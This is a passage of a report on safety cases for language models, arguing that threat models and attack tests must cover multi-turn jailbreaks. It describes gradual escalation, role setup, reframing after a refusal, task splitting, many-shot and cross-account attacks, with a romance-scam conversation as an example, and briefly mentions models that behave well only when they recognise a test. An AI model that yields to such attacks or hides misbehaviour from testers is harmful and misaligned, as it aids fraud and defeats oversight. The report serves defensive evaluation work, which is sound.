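# Multi-turn attacks in safety cases for language models: what a complete threat model must cover

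## What safety cases, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft. Since 2024, governments and AI developers have been adapting the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Part of the evidence comes from attack tests, in which testers try to make a model help with something harmful and count how often they succeed. Many of these tests consist of one message and one reply, but real users who want to misuse a chatbot can continue the conversation, build on earlier answers and change course after a refusal. An attack spread over several messages in one conversation is called a multi-turn attack, and it casts doubt on any safety case whose tests stopped at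 the first reply.

### Safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their hypothetical example, the objective is that the chance of the AI system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, and the evidence includes evaluation results and reports from outside testers. The scope specifies a setting in which anyone with a free online account can use the model and an automated monitor flags suspected violations to staff. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The objective must concern outcomes, so "We tested the system with the best available techniques" can serve as evidence but not as the objective, because it describes a process.

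A hypothetical safety case might claim that people without expertise cannot get help with a certain crime from a chatbot. The evidence is that the chatbot refused all 500 harmful requests in a test set, and the argument is that those requests resemble what such people would send. If these people would send something else, the claim could be false even if the evidence is flawless.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. After the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British plutonium-production site, Parliament passed the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and the government set up a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). The safety case first formally appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper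 Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor, 2018). British operators finished introducing that regime in November 1995, according to *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Regulators had previously written design rules for companies to follow. Buhl and colleagues explain that critics thought this approach gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

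A safety case can also be badly wrong. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had concluded in a safety case produced in 2004–05 that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one, and he calls the result "paper safety".

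The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up safety cases for AI in August 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* borrows its definition from a British defence standard and notes that two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already written something similar into their own policies. That November the institute followed with *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a worked template for arguing that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question and so needs no restraint. The template acknowledges that such an argument loses force as models improve, and that developers of more capable models may have to argue from their safeguards instead. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes the same distinction between cases that rest on a model's limits and cases that rest on measures against misuse. *An Example Safety Case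 for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer.

Developers' practice is more recent. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents part of its argument as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". That claim concerns models that might act against their developer's wishes, while this report concerns users who misuse models. A safety case about misuse needs a similar claim, that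 the developer has identified the ways people will attack.

Attack tests matter more when a safety case rests on safeguards rather than inability. If a model cannot do something, clever prompting matters little. If it can, the case depends on whether the safeguards hold against people who try to get round them, and the usual evidence is that testers tried and failed. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on such evidence. Developers call a system safe because they found nothing wrong with it at the end, whereas an aircraft maker would point to careful decisions throughout design. The institute partly shares this concern, and holds that a failed search for weaknesses is worth something only alongside positive reasons to trust the search, such as the testers' ability and good incentives. A search confined to opening messages would also need a positive reason to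 trust it.

### What a chat model receives at each turn

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Each time the user sends a message, an ordinary chat application gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies and the new message, and the model writes its next reply as a continuation of that text. The model has no separate memory of earlier turns. If a conversation becomes too long for the model to take in, the application shortens or summarises the older part.

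Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, put this into a compact notation. Let M be the model, qₜ the prompt that the user sends at turn t, and rₜ the reply. Then

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where Hₜ₋₁ is the history, that is, all the pairs of prompt and reply from turn 1 to turn t − 1. After each reply the new pair joins the history, and the next turn starts from there. At turn five the model therefore works from nine pieces of text: four earlier prompts, its own four replies, and the new prompt.

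A test that sends one prompt and judges one reply starts from an empty history, so it measures r₁ = M(q₁ | ∅). Repeating it with ten thousand different prompts shows much more about how the model behaves on first messages, but it doesn't measure M(q | H) for any non-empty history H. Testers may have good reasons to think that the behaviour carries over, but those reasons must come from outside the test.

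Anthropic has published an example that shows how much the conversation history can matter. As Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a user presents a romance scam, bit by bit, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The user might first ask where widowed people in their sixties look for company online, then how to tell from a profile whether someone is well off, then how to word a warm first message, and finally how soon it is natural to bring up money. Someone helping a relative might ask any one of these questions, but together they describe a target, a way to find her and a way to gain her trust.

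If a tester sends only the last question, the model receives a query about dating etiquette, without the three earlier exchanges about lonely and well-off strangers. Those exchanges contain clues that could help an attentive model recognise a fraud. They could also make the model more likely to comply, because they contain the kindly cover story and three replies in which the model has already gone along with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this second effect as typical of multi-turn attacks, in which the model may have accepted parts of the framing by the time the request becomes pointed. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between models.

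The nephew in the example may be real, so a developer cannot simply train the model to refuse early. Kumari writes that Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does the same in a public index, which scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Jailbreaks, attackers and judges

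A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as banning accounts or training a model to refuse. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A single-turn attack puts the whole jailbreak into one prompt, and the tester judges one reply. A multi-turn attack spreads the jailbreak over several turns of the same conversation, so later messages can depend on earlier replies. Most of those messages need not look like an attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, the early turns often only collect related information or set a friendly tone, and not every reply along the way has to be harmful.

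An adaptive attacker changes approach after seeing how the system responds. Adaptation is separate from the number of turns, though people often speak of them together. An attacker who writes five messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the model replies, is running a multi-turn attack that isn't adaptive. Another attacker might send a single prompt, read the refusal, and try a reworded version in a new conversation, which is adaptive even though each conversation has only one turn. Zhang and colleagues' test software can either plan all prompts beforehand or write each one based on the replies so far. After every reply it also decides, as a human attacker does, whether to go on, retry the current step, go back to an earlier point or give up.

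A judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack worked. In large tests it is usually another language model with written criteria. A judge can look at the latest reply alone or at the entire history. This choice could change the result in the romance-scam conversation, where a judge that reads only the fourth reply finds polite advice about dating, while one that reads all four turns finds help with a fraud. Anthropic recommends assessing the complete conversation, and according to Kumari, a model fails under its approach if it gives one inappropriate reply at any point. Automated judges may also make mistakes, such as rating a reply as safe because it carries a warning, even though harmful content follows.

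Test results are usually summarized as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks judged successful. Its meaning depends on what counts as one attack. Zhang and colleagues use 159 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test set, and report the percentage of goals for which the judge accepts a reply from the model as meeting the goal. An ASR of 10% on that measure means about 16 goals out of 159. The ASR doesn't show how many messages, retries and restarts the attacker needed for each goal, so readers also need the attempt budget, the test's limit on all three, to interpret it. Two developers could both publish "10%" when one gave attackers one message per goal and the other gave them one hundred, and the second model would have withstood far more.

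### The model and the deployed system

People often confuse the claim that a model refuses harmful requests with the claim that a product prevents harm. The second claim is broader because it covers everything the developer has put around the model, as well as the model's own behavior.

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example has trained its model to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training is the only safeguard inside the model. The developer also runs classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and harmful. One checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and the reply together before the user sees the reply. Users who keep making suspicious requests are temporarily suspended, then warned, then banned, and identity checks make it hard to return under a new name. The developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks,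 and it retrains the model and the classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Each claim can hold while the other fails. A model may comply with a harmful request while a classifier blocks the reply, so the jailbreak works on the model but the user gets nothing. A model may also refuse every prompt in a test set while the product still helps someone do damage, because they asked in a way the test set didn't cover. Published refusal rates can blur the difference, since a refusal returned through a developer's API (the interface through which other software uses the model) may come from either the model or a filter in front of it. Artificial Analysis therefore distinguishes API refusals from model refusals.

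Conversations affect the two claims differently. Some outer safeguards should work better against a long attack than a short one, because each suspicious message is another chance to notice the account sending it. A test of the bare model would miss this and make the product look weaker than it is. A developer may also let the classifiers read only the latest exchange or the whole conversation. These two designs could behave quite differently against the romance scam, but a test with an empty history would not show the difference, because the latest exchange is then the whole conversation.

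OpenAI says it evaluates both its models and its safeguards at each stage, and uses several layers of protection so that if one lets something through, others can catch it. This reasoning is sound as long as the layers fail for different reasons. A harmful conversation might get past both the model's refusal training and a classifier that checks one message at a time because each message looks innocent on its own. A developer who counted these as two independent barriers would overestimate the protection they provide.

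Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". For claims about misuse, what the evaluation has to cover depends on the threat model. A threat model states who may attack, what they want, what access and resources they have, and how they may proceed. This report covers what a threat model must list, and what developers must then test, before they can say that a language model, or the product built around it, withstands attackers who can keep talking to it.

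## How a safety case argues from attack tests to a claim of safety

Suppose testers spend a month attacking a chatbot and get it to answer 12 of 200 harmful requests. The developer can't estimate from this result alone how much harm the chatbot would cause, because that also depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much the answers would help them. Clymer and colleagues account for these factors in the example safety case that the AI Security Institute published in May 2025.

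The hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant does not raise a certain kind of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths per year, above a threshold T. The argument rests on three claims. First, the assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm. Second, the risk along that route stays below T while the safeguards work and the developer follows its procedures. Third, the safeguards will stay in place as long as the assistant is available. Attack tests bear mainly on the second claim. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. Capability tests and expert judgement have to rule out extra risk from anyone else.

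### Measuring the effort of evading safeguards

Threat specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. A red team then tries to get the requests answered while the developer records the time. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. For example, a tester might get nothing for thirty hours, find a method that works, and collect ten answers in the next two hours. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards).

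The testers have to be at least as good at attacking the model as the novices they stand in for, since otherwise the measured effort would be too high. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers reword a request, split it up, or assemble an answer from parts of replies across any number of interactions. Testers can also buy jailbreaks and use other AI models. They can start with whichever requests look easiest, which a real novice working through a plan could not do. The developer pays contractors a bonus for success and pays outside participants only when they succeed. Contractors should hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain if the model goes on sale.

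Testers who keep losing their accounts to bans spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open during the test, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds the time needed to replace it to their hours worked. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes 15 hours, and a tester worked for 40 hours and would have lost two accounts, the developer records 70 hours.

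The developer makes a similar correction for the daily retraining on newly found jailbreaks. A tester with a working method could fulfil the whole set of requests before the next update, but a novice, in the example, would use at most three answers a day. So during the test the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner. It then pools the corrected curves and extrapolates from them to estimate how long it takes to fulfil any given number of requests.

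### From effort to risk

Uplift is how much using a system raises a person's chance of causing harm. The uplift model in the example case needs seven inputs, only one of which comes from attack tests.

| Input | Symbol | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | a | Threat specialists |
| Damage per successful attempt | D | Threat specialists |
| How long novices keep going | f(t) | Threat specialists |
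| Chance of success after time t, without the assistant | p_none(t) | Threat specialists |
| Chance of success after time t, with an unprotected assistant | p_pre(t) | Threat specialists, using capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Q | Threat specialists, using capability tests |
| Extra time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | E(r) | Attack tests |

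The expected damage per year in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

that is, the number of attempts, times the damage each success does, times the average chance of success over all the lengths of time that novices might invest. The output is the uplift, U = R_post − R_none, where R_post is the risk with the protected assistant and R_none the risk with no assistant at all. (The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, evidently by mistake, since the uplift could then never be positive.) To find the chance of success with the protected assistant, the developer shifts the curve for the unprotected one:

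p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who has had r requests answered has made as much progress as he would have without safeguards, but it took him E(r) longer.

An invented example shows how much depends on E(r). Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt requires answers to 100 requests, made at five a day, and has a 10% chance of success with those answers and no chance without them. With an unprotected assistant, getting the answers would take 20 days. If the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days, and perhaps 5% of novices would keep going that long. The expected number of successes is then 50 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.25 a year.

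Now suppose the red team was allowed to send only single prompts, and that people who hold a conversation with the assistant need 10 extra days rather than 60. A novice then needs 30 days in all. If 30% of novices last that long, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 1.5 a year, six times the developer's figure. The mistake is in E(r), and no later step in the calculation reveals it, because every other input is the same in both versions. A benchmark that reports only the percentage of prompts that worked is even less useful to the developer, because it gives no value for E(r). The developer would have to guess how long a person takes to write, send and revise a prompt.

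A single-prompt test can also make evasion look easier than it is, because it leaves out the time attackers lose when monitoring flags a long conversation. But overestimating attackers' effort weakens the safety case more than underestimating it, because the case needs a cautious estimate that real attackers will not beat.

Attack tests also often lack the comparison with p_none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears and for rarely measuring what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. A jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would return gives little uplift, however easy the jailbreak is to find.

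Clymer and colleagues make modelling assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". For example, they assume that novices will send the same requests in the same order to a protected assistant as to an unprotected one. But someone who gets better results from roundabout questions may ask for quite different things. They also assume that attempts are independent of each other, which is doubtful if attackers share methods.

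### Watching the risk after release

Safeguards can weaken after release as more people look for ways around them and publish what they find. The developer therefore keeps the red team working, lets its members search social media and black markets as a novice could, and adds the new results to the uplift model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions a bounty for reported jailbreaks as another source of ongoing evidence. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed T, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

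The one-month figure is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, makes the safeguards useless. With the example's parameters, the risk then takes three months to cross T, because novices need time to turn answers into harm. A one-month response is fast enough if the developer notices the jailbreak within about two months. A red team that sends only single prompts might never notice a jailbreak that takes several turns. A month would be too long for harms that someone could cause within a few days, however quickly the developer noticed the jailbreak.

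### Inability and alignment arguments

A developer whose model is too weak to help an attacker can make an inability argument, which needs no estimate of E(r). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through such an argument for cyberattacks. They divide the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical person without security expertise looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. As a proxy for real attacks, the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems. The inability claim holds if the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

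Tests for an inability argument are meant to measure the most help the model can give, so refusals are irrelevant. Conversation still matters, because a user who gets a half-right answer can report the error and ask again, and a test that stops at the first answer may underestimate the help available. Goemans and colleagues list experiments with human users as a possible evaluation, and those could capture follow-up questions. Inability arguments weaken as models improve because test results get closer to the danger threshold, where, as the AI Security Institute explains, uncertainty about the tests and the threshold matters more.

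An alignment argument concerns the model's own aims. It holds that a system will not pursue seriously harmful ends of its own accord, although it could. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. The developer would have to defend four claims:

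1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Systems that play those strategies give wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in the setting where the company uses the system.

The sketch relies mainly on theory about training rather than test results, and its authors do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

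Testing can reveal misbehaviour, but a clean record is hard to interpret when the model itself may be the adversary, because a model with harmful aims could behave well whenever it recognises a test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) even suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception.

An alignment argument would not rule out misuse either. In the romance-scam conversation described earlier, a model with no harmful aims could help the scammer because it believed his story. A safeguards case also needs some support from the other two kinds of argument. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe has to argue that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and the AI Security Institute notes that a safeguards case must still show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

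### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose testers draw 300 prompts independently from a large collection and none succeeds. If the true success rate across the collection were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% that chance is about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower still, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. For n tests without a success, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 99% confidence, the bound for 300 tests rises to about 1.5%. A 95% bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 tests without a success.

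Researchers who study the side effects of drugs face the same statistical problem. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and readers should ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. The question about duration also applies to chatbots. A trial that followed each patient for an hour would reveal little about effects that take a month to appear, however many patients it included.

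The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten basic ideas, they amount to closer to ten tests than 300. The model's settings matter too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates confidence intervals for how often one model replies harmfully to one prompt, and the intervals change with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Harmful replies from well-trained models are so rare that ordinary sampling usually puts the lower bound at zero. The paper's method therefore steers the model's word choice towards harmful text to obtain a higher lower bound that is still mathematically valid.

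The bound describes the average success rate over the collection that the testers sampled, while an attacker looks for whatever works best. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of approaching a model, of which 999 never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is 0.05%. Testers who make 300 attempts, choosing an approach at random each time, have an 86% chance of seeing only failures, and they would then correctly report that the average rate is below 1%. An attacker who knows the approach that works needs two tries on average. If that approach requires a conversation and the collection contains only single prompts, the testers will not find it however many prompts they send.

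*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) shows mathematically that an adversary who knows the chance of failure for every starting condition, and wants to cause a failure in as few rounds as possible, should choose the condition with the highest chance and repeat it. Testers don't know these chances, so the paper has them train a predictor of failure, draw a batch of random starting conditions, and run the one the predictor rates most dangerous. This method can find bad cases, but if it finds none, testers can't claim a bound like 3/n, because the conditions they ran are no longer a random sample. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), on AI agents that use software tools, finds a similar limit for statistical guarantees that developers calibrate on harmless data. These guarantees require later inputs to resemble the calibration data, and an adversary can make sure they don't.

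*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts by multiplying the safety levels of individual turns to get a lower bound on the safety of a whole conversation. If the model is at least 99% safe on every turn, the bound falls to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, after 20 turns. The paper derives tighter bounds from regularities in how conversations develop, and six models were safer in its experiments than those bounds guaranteed. But even the simple calculation requires the model's lowest safety level across all possible conversation histories, which single-turn tests with an empty history don't measure.

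*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* concludes that safety researchers should bound the worst outcomes instead of reporting averages. It compares this with nuclear regulation, where expected outcomes alone are not enough to judge whether a plant is safe. The comparison also applies to the uplift model, because its output is an average. An expected value can be low because harm is unlikely or because it would be mild, and a regulator may want to treat those cases differently.

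### Defeaters for a claim based on single prompts

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of a safety case, which the developer must answer or accept. Suppose a developer claims that novices cannot get harmful help from its product, and offers 300 refused single prompts as evidence. Reviewers could raise at least these defeaters:

| Step in the argument | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| The prompts resemble what attackers would send | Attackers may hold a conversation, or ask for harmless-looking parts and put the answers together |
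| The testers are at least as capable as the attackers | The testers had no chance to respond to a refusal, and attackers do |
| The tested safeguards work like the deployed ones | A filter that reads one exchange at a time and a filter that reads whole conversations see the same text on a first message |
| The judge recognises harmful help | Several replies may add up to harmful help when no single reply does |
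| The tests are independent | Many of the prompts may be rewordings of a few |
| The result will still hold next month | Attackers find and share new methods after release |

A model could refuse every harmful prompt and still give an attacker what he needs if he splits the task into harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker with access to two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that refuses nothing but cannot do hard tasks by itself. An attacker who asks the strong model only innocuous-looking questions can still do much better than with the weak model alone. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that users can build the next step of a jailbreak from the model's own replies, which is another reason to examine whole conversations.

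A developer can answer a defeater by adding evidence, changing the product, or narrowing the claim. For example, 300 refusals could support the narrower claim that "the model refuses single prompts of these kinds", but that claim would be of little use to someone deciding whether to release a product that lets people reply.

Small doubts about each part of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a reviewer needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If one component were the assumption that single prompts represent real attacks, and reviewers were only 80% confident in it, their confidence in the conclusion could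 not exceed 80%, however strong the other components were. Barrett and colleagues caution that their figures apply to independent claims that must all be true. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion could justify more confidence.

They also tried to estimate how likely particular defeaters were by questioning 50 instances of a small OpenAI model over several rounds. The procedure gave a 68% probability that overall scores in the cyber case miss real capabilities, with little variation between runs. Copies of one model may agree because they share blind spots, so the small variation is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

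Their advice on finding defeaters seems more useful. People who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers to look for flaws, first from inside the company and then from outside it. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch a missile by accident. Their checklist for developers also includes a question about "low-skill but persistent attackers", a group that a test with one message per attacker leaves out by design.

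### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers are writing safety cases in the engineering sense. AI researchers recommend the method because it has worked in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason holds only if they keep the practices that made it work there. In those industries, engineers begin by listing hazards. They remove those they can and make the others less likely or less severe. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the engineers keep a log of hazards for as long as the system exists. In Britain they work to the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets them stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

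Feakins and colleagues find little in AI safety cases about development choices, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data. They also find faults in how the cases are constructed. In Goemans and colleagues' template, for example, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim, so a reviewer can't challenge the reasoning.

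Clymer and colleagues' example addresses part of this criticism. Their case is quantitative and continues after release, when the developer keeps testing, updates its estimate and has to act if it rises. They call a safety case an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification, which is close to what the engineers ask for.

It is less clear how far to trust the numbers. Feakins and colleagues expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as language models. Goemans and colleagues declined to set a numerical risk threshold because it would suggest a precision that nobody could yet achieve. Clymer and colleagues concede that their model is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right if developers use it to find out which assumptions matter most. In the invented case above,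 the figures of 0.25 and 1.5 successes a year mean little by themselves, but the sixfold gap between them shows that the developer should measure E(r) with conversations before refining anything else.

The example case includes little about development. Clymer and colleagues mention filtering the training data and making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, but their hypothetical developer relies on controlling access to knowledge already in the model. An engineer would have started earlier, perhaps by entering "user continues after a refusal" in the hazard log before anyone built a classifier. The developer could then have chosen a classifier that reads whole conversations and used the attack tests to check whether it worked.

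## The kinds of attack a threat model has to list

A threat model for a chatbot has to list several kinds of attack, including a user continuing after a refusal. A developer can find the others by asking what an attacker carries over from one message to the next. Someone who sends only one message carries nothing over, but someone who sends a second can build on the first using his own notes, the conversation history that the model rereads at every turn, or something the product stores outside the conversation, such as a file or a memory about the user.

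A defender can't watch the conversation history, the attacker's notes and the stored files equally well. A filter that reads whole conversations sees the history, but the attacker's notes are on his own computer, and the filter may never read the part of the product that holds the stored files. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 methods of multi-turn attack, similarly describes an attacker who keeps a current strategy, a record of every conversation so far, and any information that links the conversations. The developer's monitor reads one turn, one conversation or several linked conversations, and it can miss an attack if it reads too little.

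The table classifies nine kinds of attack by what carries over. The unit of testing is what a tester must run and judge as one trial.

| Kind of attack | What carries over | Unit of testing |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | Nothing | One prompt and its reply |
| Repeated or varied prompts | Notes on what failed | One harmful goal, with every attempt at it |
| Gradual escalation | A history that moves towards the goal | One conversation |
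| A role or framing set up early | A premise the model has accepted | One conversation, from the setup to the request that relies on it |
| Reframing after a refusal | The refusal | The refusal and the turns after it |
| Splitting a task within a conversation | Partial answers in the history | All the replies in the conversation together |
| Very long context | A large amount of earlier text | One goal, tried at several lengths |
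| Splitting across conversations, accounts or models | Partial answers in the attacker's notes | One harmful task, over every conversation it uses |
| Steps through tools or stored memory | Files, records or memories | One task, from a clean start to the last action |

### Single prompts, fixed or varied

A test with one fixed prompt checks whether the safeguards recognise a harmful request that arrives in a single message. Some of the best-known benchmarks check only this. HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems* that both benchmarks stop after one reply. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells software for defending AI systems and so has a commercial interest in such gaps.

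An attacker can send the same prompt many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test suite that sends each prompt once would report a success rate of 1%. Testers who allow retries use ASR@N, the share of harmful goals that the attacker reaches at least once within N attempts.

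Extrapolating from ASR@N measured at a small N is risky. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half of the goals and a 0.01% chance on the other half. Then ASR@10 is about 9%, ASR@100 is about 44%, and ASR@1,000 is only about 55%, because the attacker has achieved nearly all the easy goals and few of the hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends many variations of one prompt. Contrary to earlier work, it found that success does not follow a fixed power law as N grows, and it attributes part of the reported pattern to the hardest prompts in a finite test set. Its experiments covered only open-weight models of intermediate size.

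Many attacks also have adjustable settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a success rate for one setting is incomplete without the spread of results across the others. A developer who has tested only one version of an attack shouldn't treat that whole kind of attack as covered.

### Attacks within one conversation

In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards the goal in small steps. This tests the assumption that the model, or a filter, notices where a conversation is heading even when each message is close to the last. A single-prompt suite can't usefully include the decisive message, because a request like "Now make that more persuasive" means nothing without the history. Crescendo is the best-known attack of this kind, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that it works less well on models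 that keep no history or can take in only a little text.

Escalation can also fail without a refusal. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for conversations that begin with how to break into someone's computer and end in a discussion of the ethics of hacking. The judge therefore has to compare the answer with the original goal, because a test that counts every non-refusal as a success would count the ethics discussion too.

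An attacker can instead set up a role or a story early and use it several turns later. The conversation can stay innocent until the last message. The romance scammer's widowed relative is an example. Such an attack tests whether the model reconsiders a premise when the requests that rely on it change. Many single-prompt suites contain role-play prompts, but these state the role and the request together, so they can't show whether a model still follows the role ten turns later. A tester can find out by varying the number of turns between the setup and the request.

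After a refusal, an attacker may reframe the request in the same conversation by giving a reason, narrowing the request or claiming that the model misunderstood. A single-prompt suite misses this attack because it records the first refusal as a pass and stops. Honest users also reframe requests, as when a locksmith explains why he asked about a lock. An attacker could instead take the reworded request to a new conversation, but that would be a varied prompt, since the model would no longer see its earlier refusal. The two tests may give different results, so neither can replace the other.

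An attacker can split a harmful task across a conversation so that each message asks for a part that looks harmless. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes attacks in which the model's safety training works on every turn except the last, when the model combines the parts. The attacker can also combine the parts without the model, and then no turn contains the harmful result. This possibility challenges the assumption that harmful help appears in a single reply, which some conversational benchmarks also make in their scoring. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply from 1 to 10 and gives the dialogue its lowest score. This rule catches a single bad reply but would pass a dialogue in which individually acceptable replies add up to a harmful plan.

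A model that behaves safely at ordinary context lengths may not do so when it has far more text to read. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the context with many invented dialogues. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) says this works by "crowding out" the safety instructions, and classes the method among attacks that do not adapt to the model's replies. The attacker can put all the dialogues into a single message, but a test suite of short prompts would still miss the attack.

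An attack belongs on the list even after a developer adds a safeguard that seems to stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that many-shot jailbreaking works on models without classifiers but was absent from the successful attacks on a system that had them. The paper describes this as a sign that attackers target the weakest component. The classifiers may have stopped many-shot jailbreaking, or the testers may have found an easier attack, and only a test aimed at long contexts would show which.

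### Attacks that leave the conversation

The scammer could ask his three questions in separate conversations, from separate accounts. A filter applied to whole conversations would then find only one ordinary question in each. Splitting a task this way tests the assumption that the developer can see enough of it in one place to recognise it. Li and colleagues propose linking the conversations, but a developer can link only the conversations it has, so if the attacker uses models from two companies, each company sees only part of the task.

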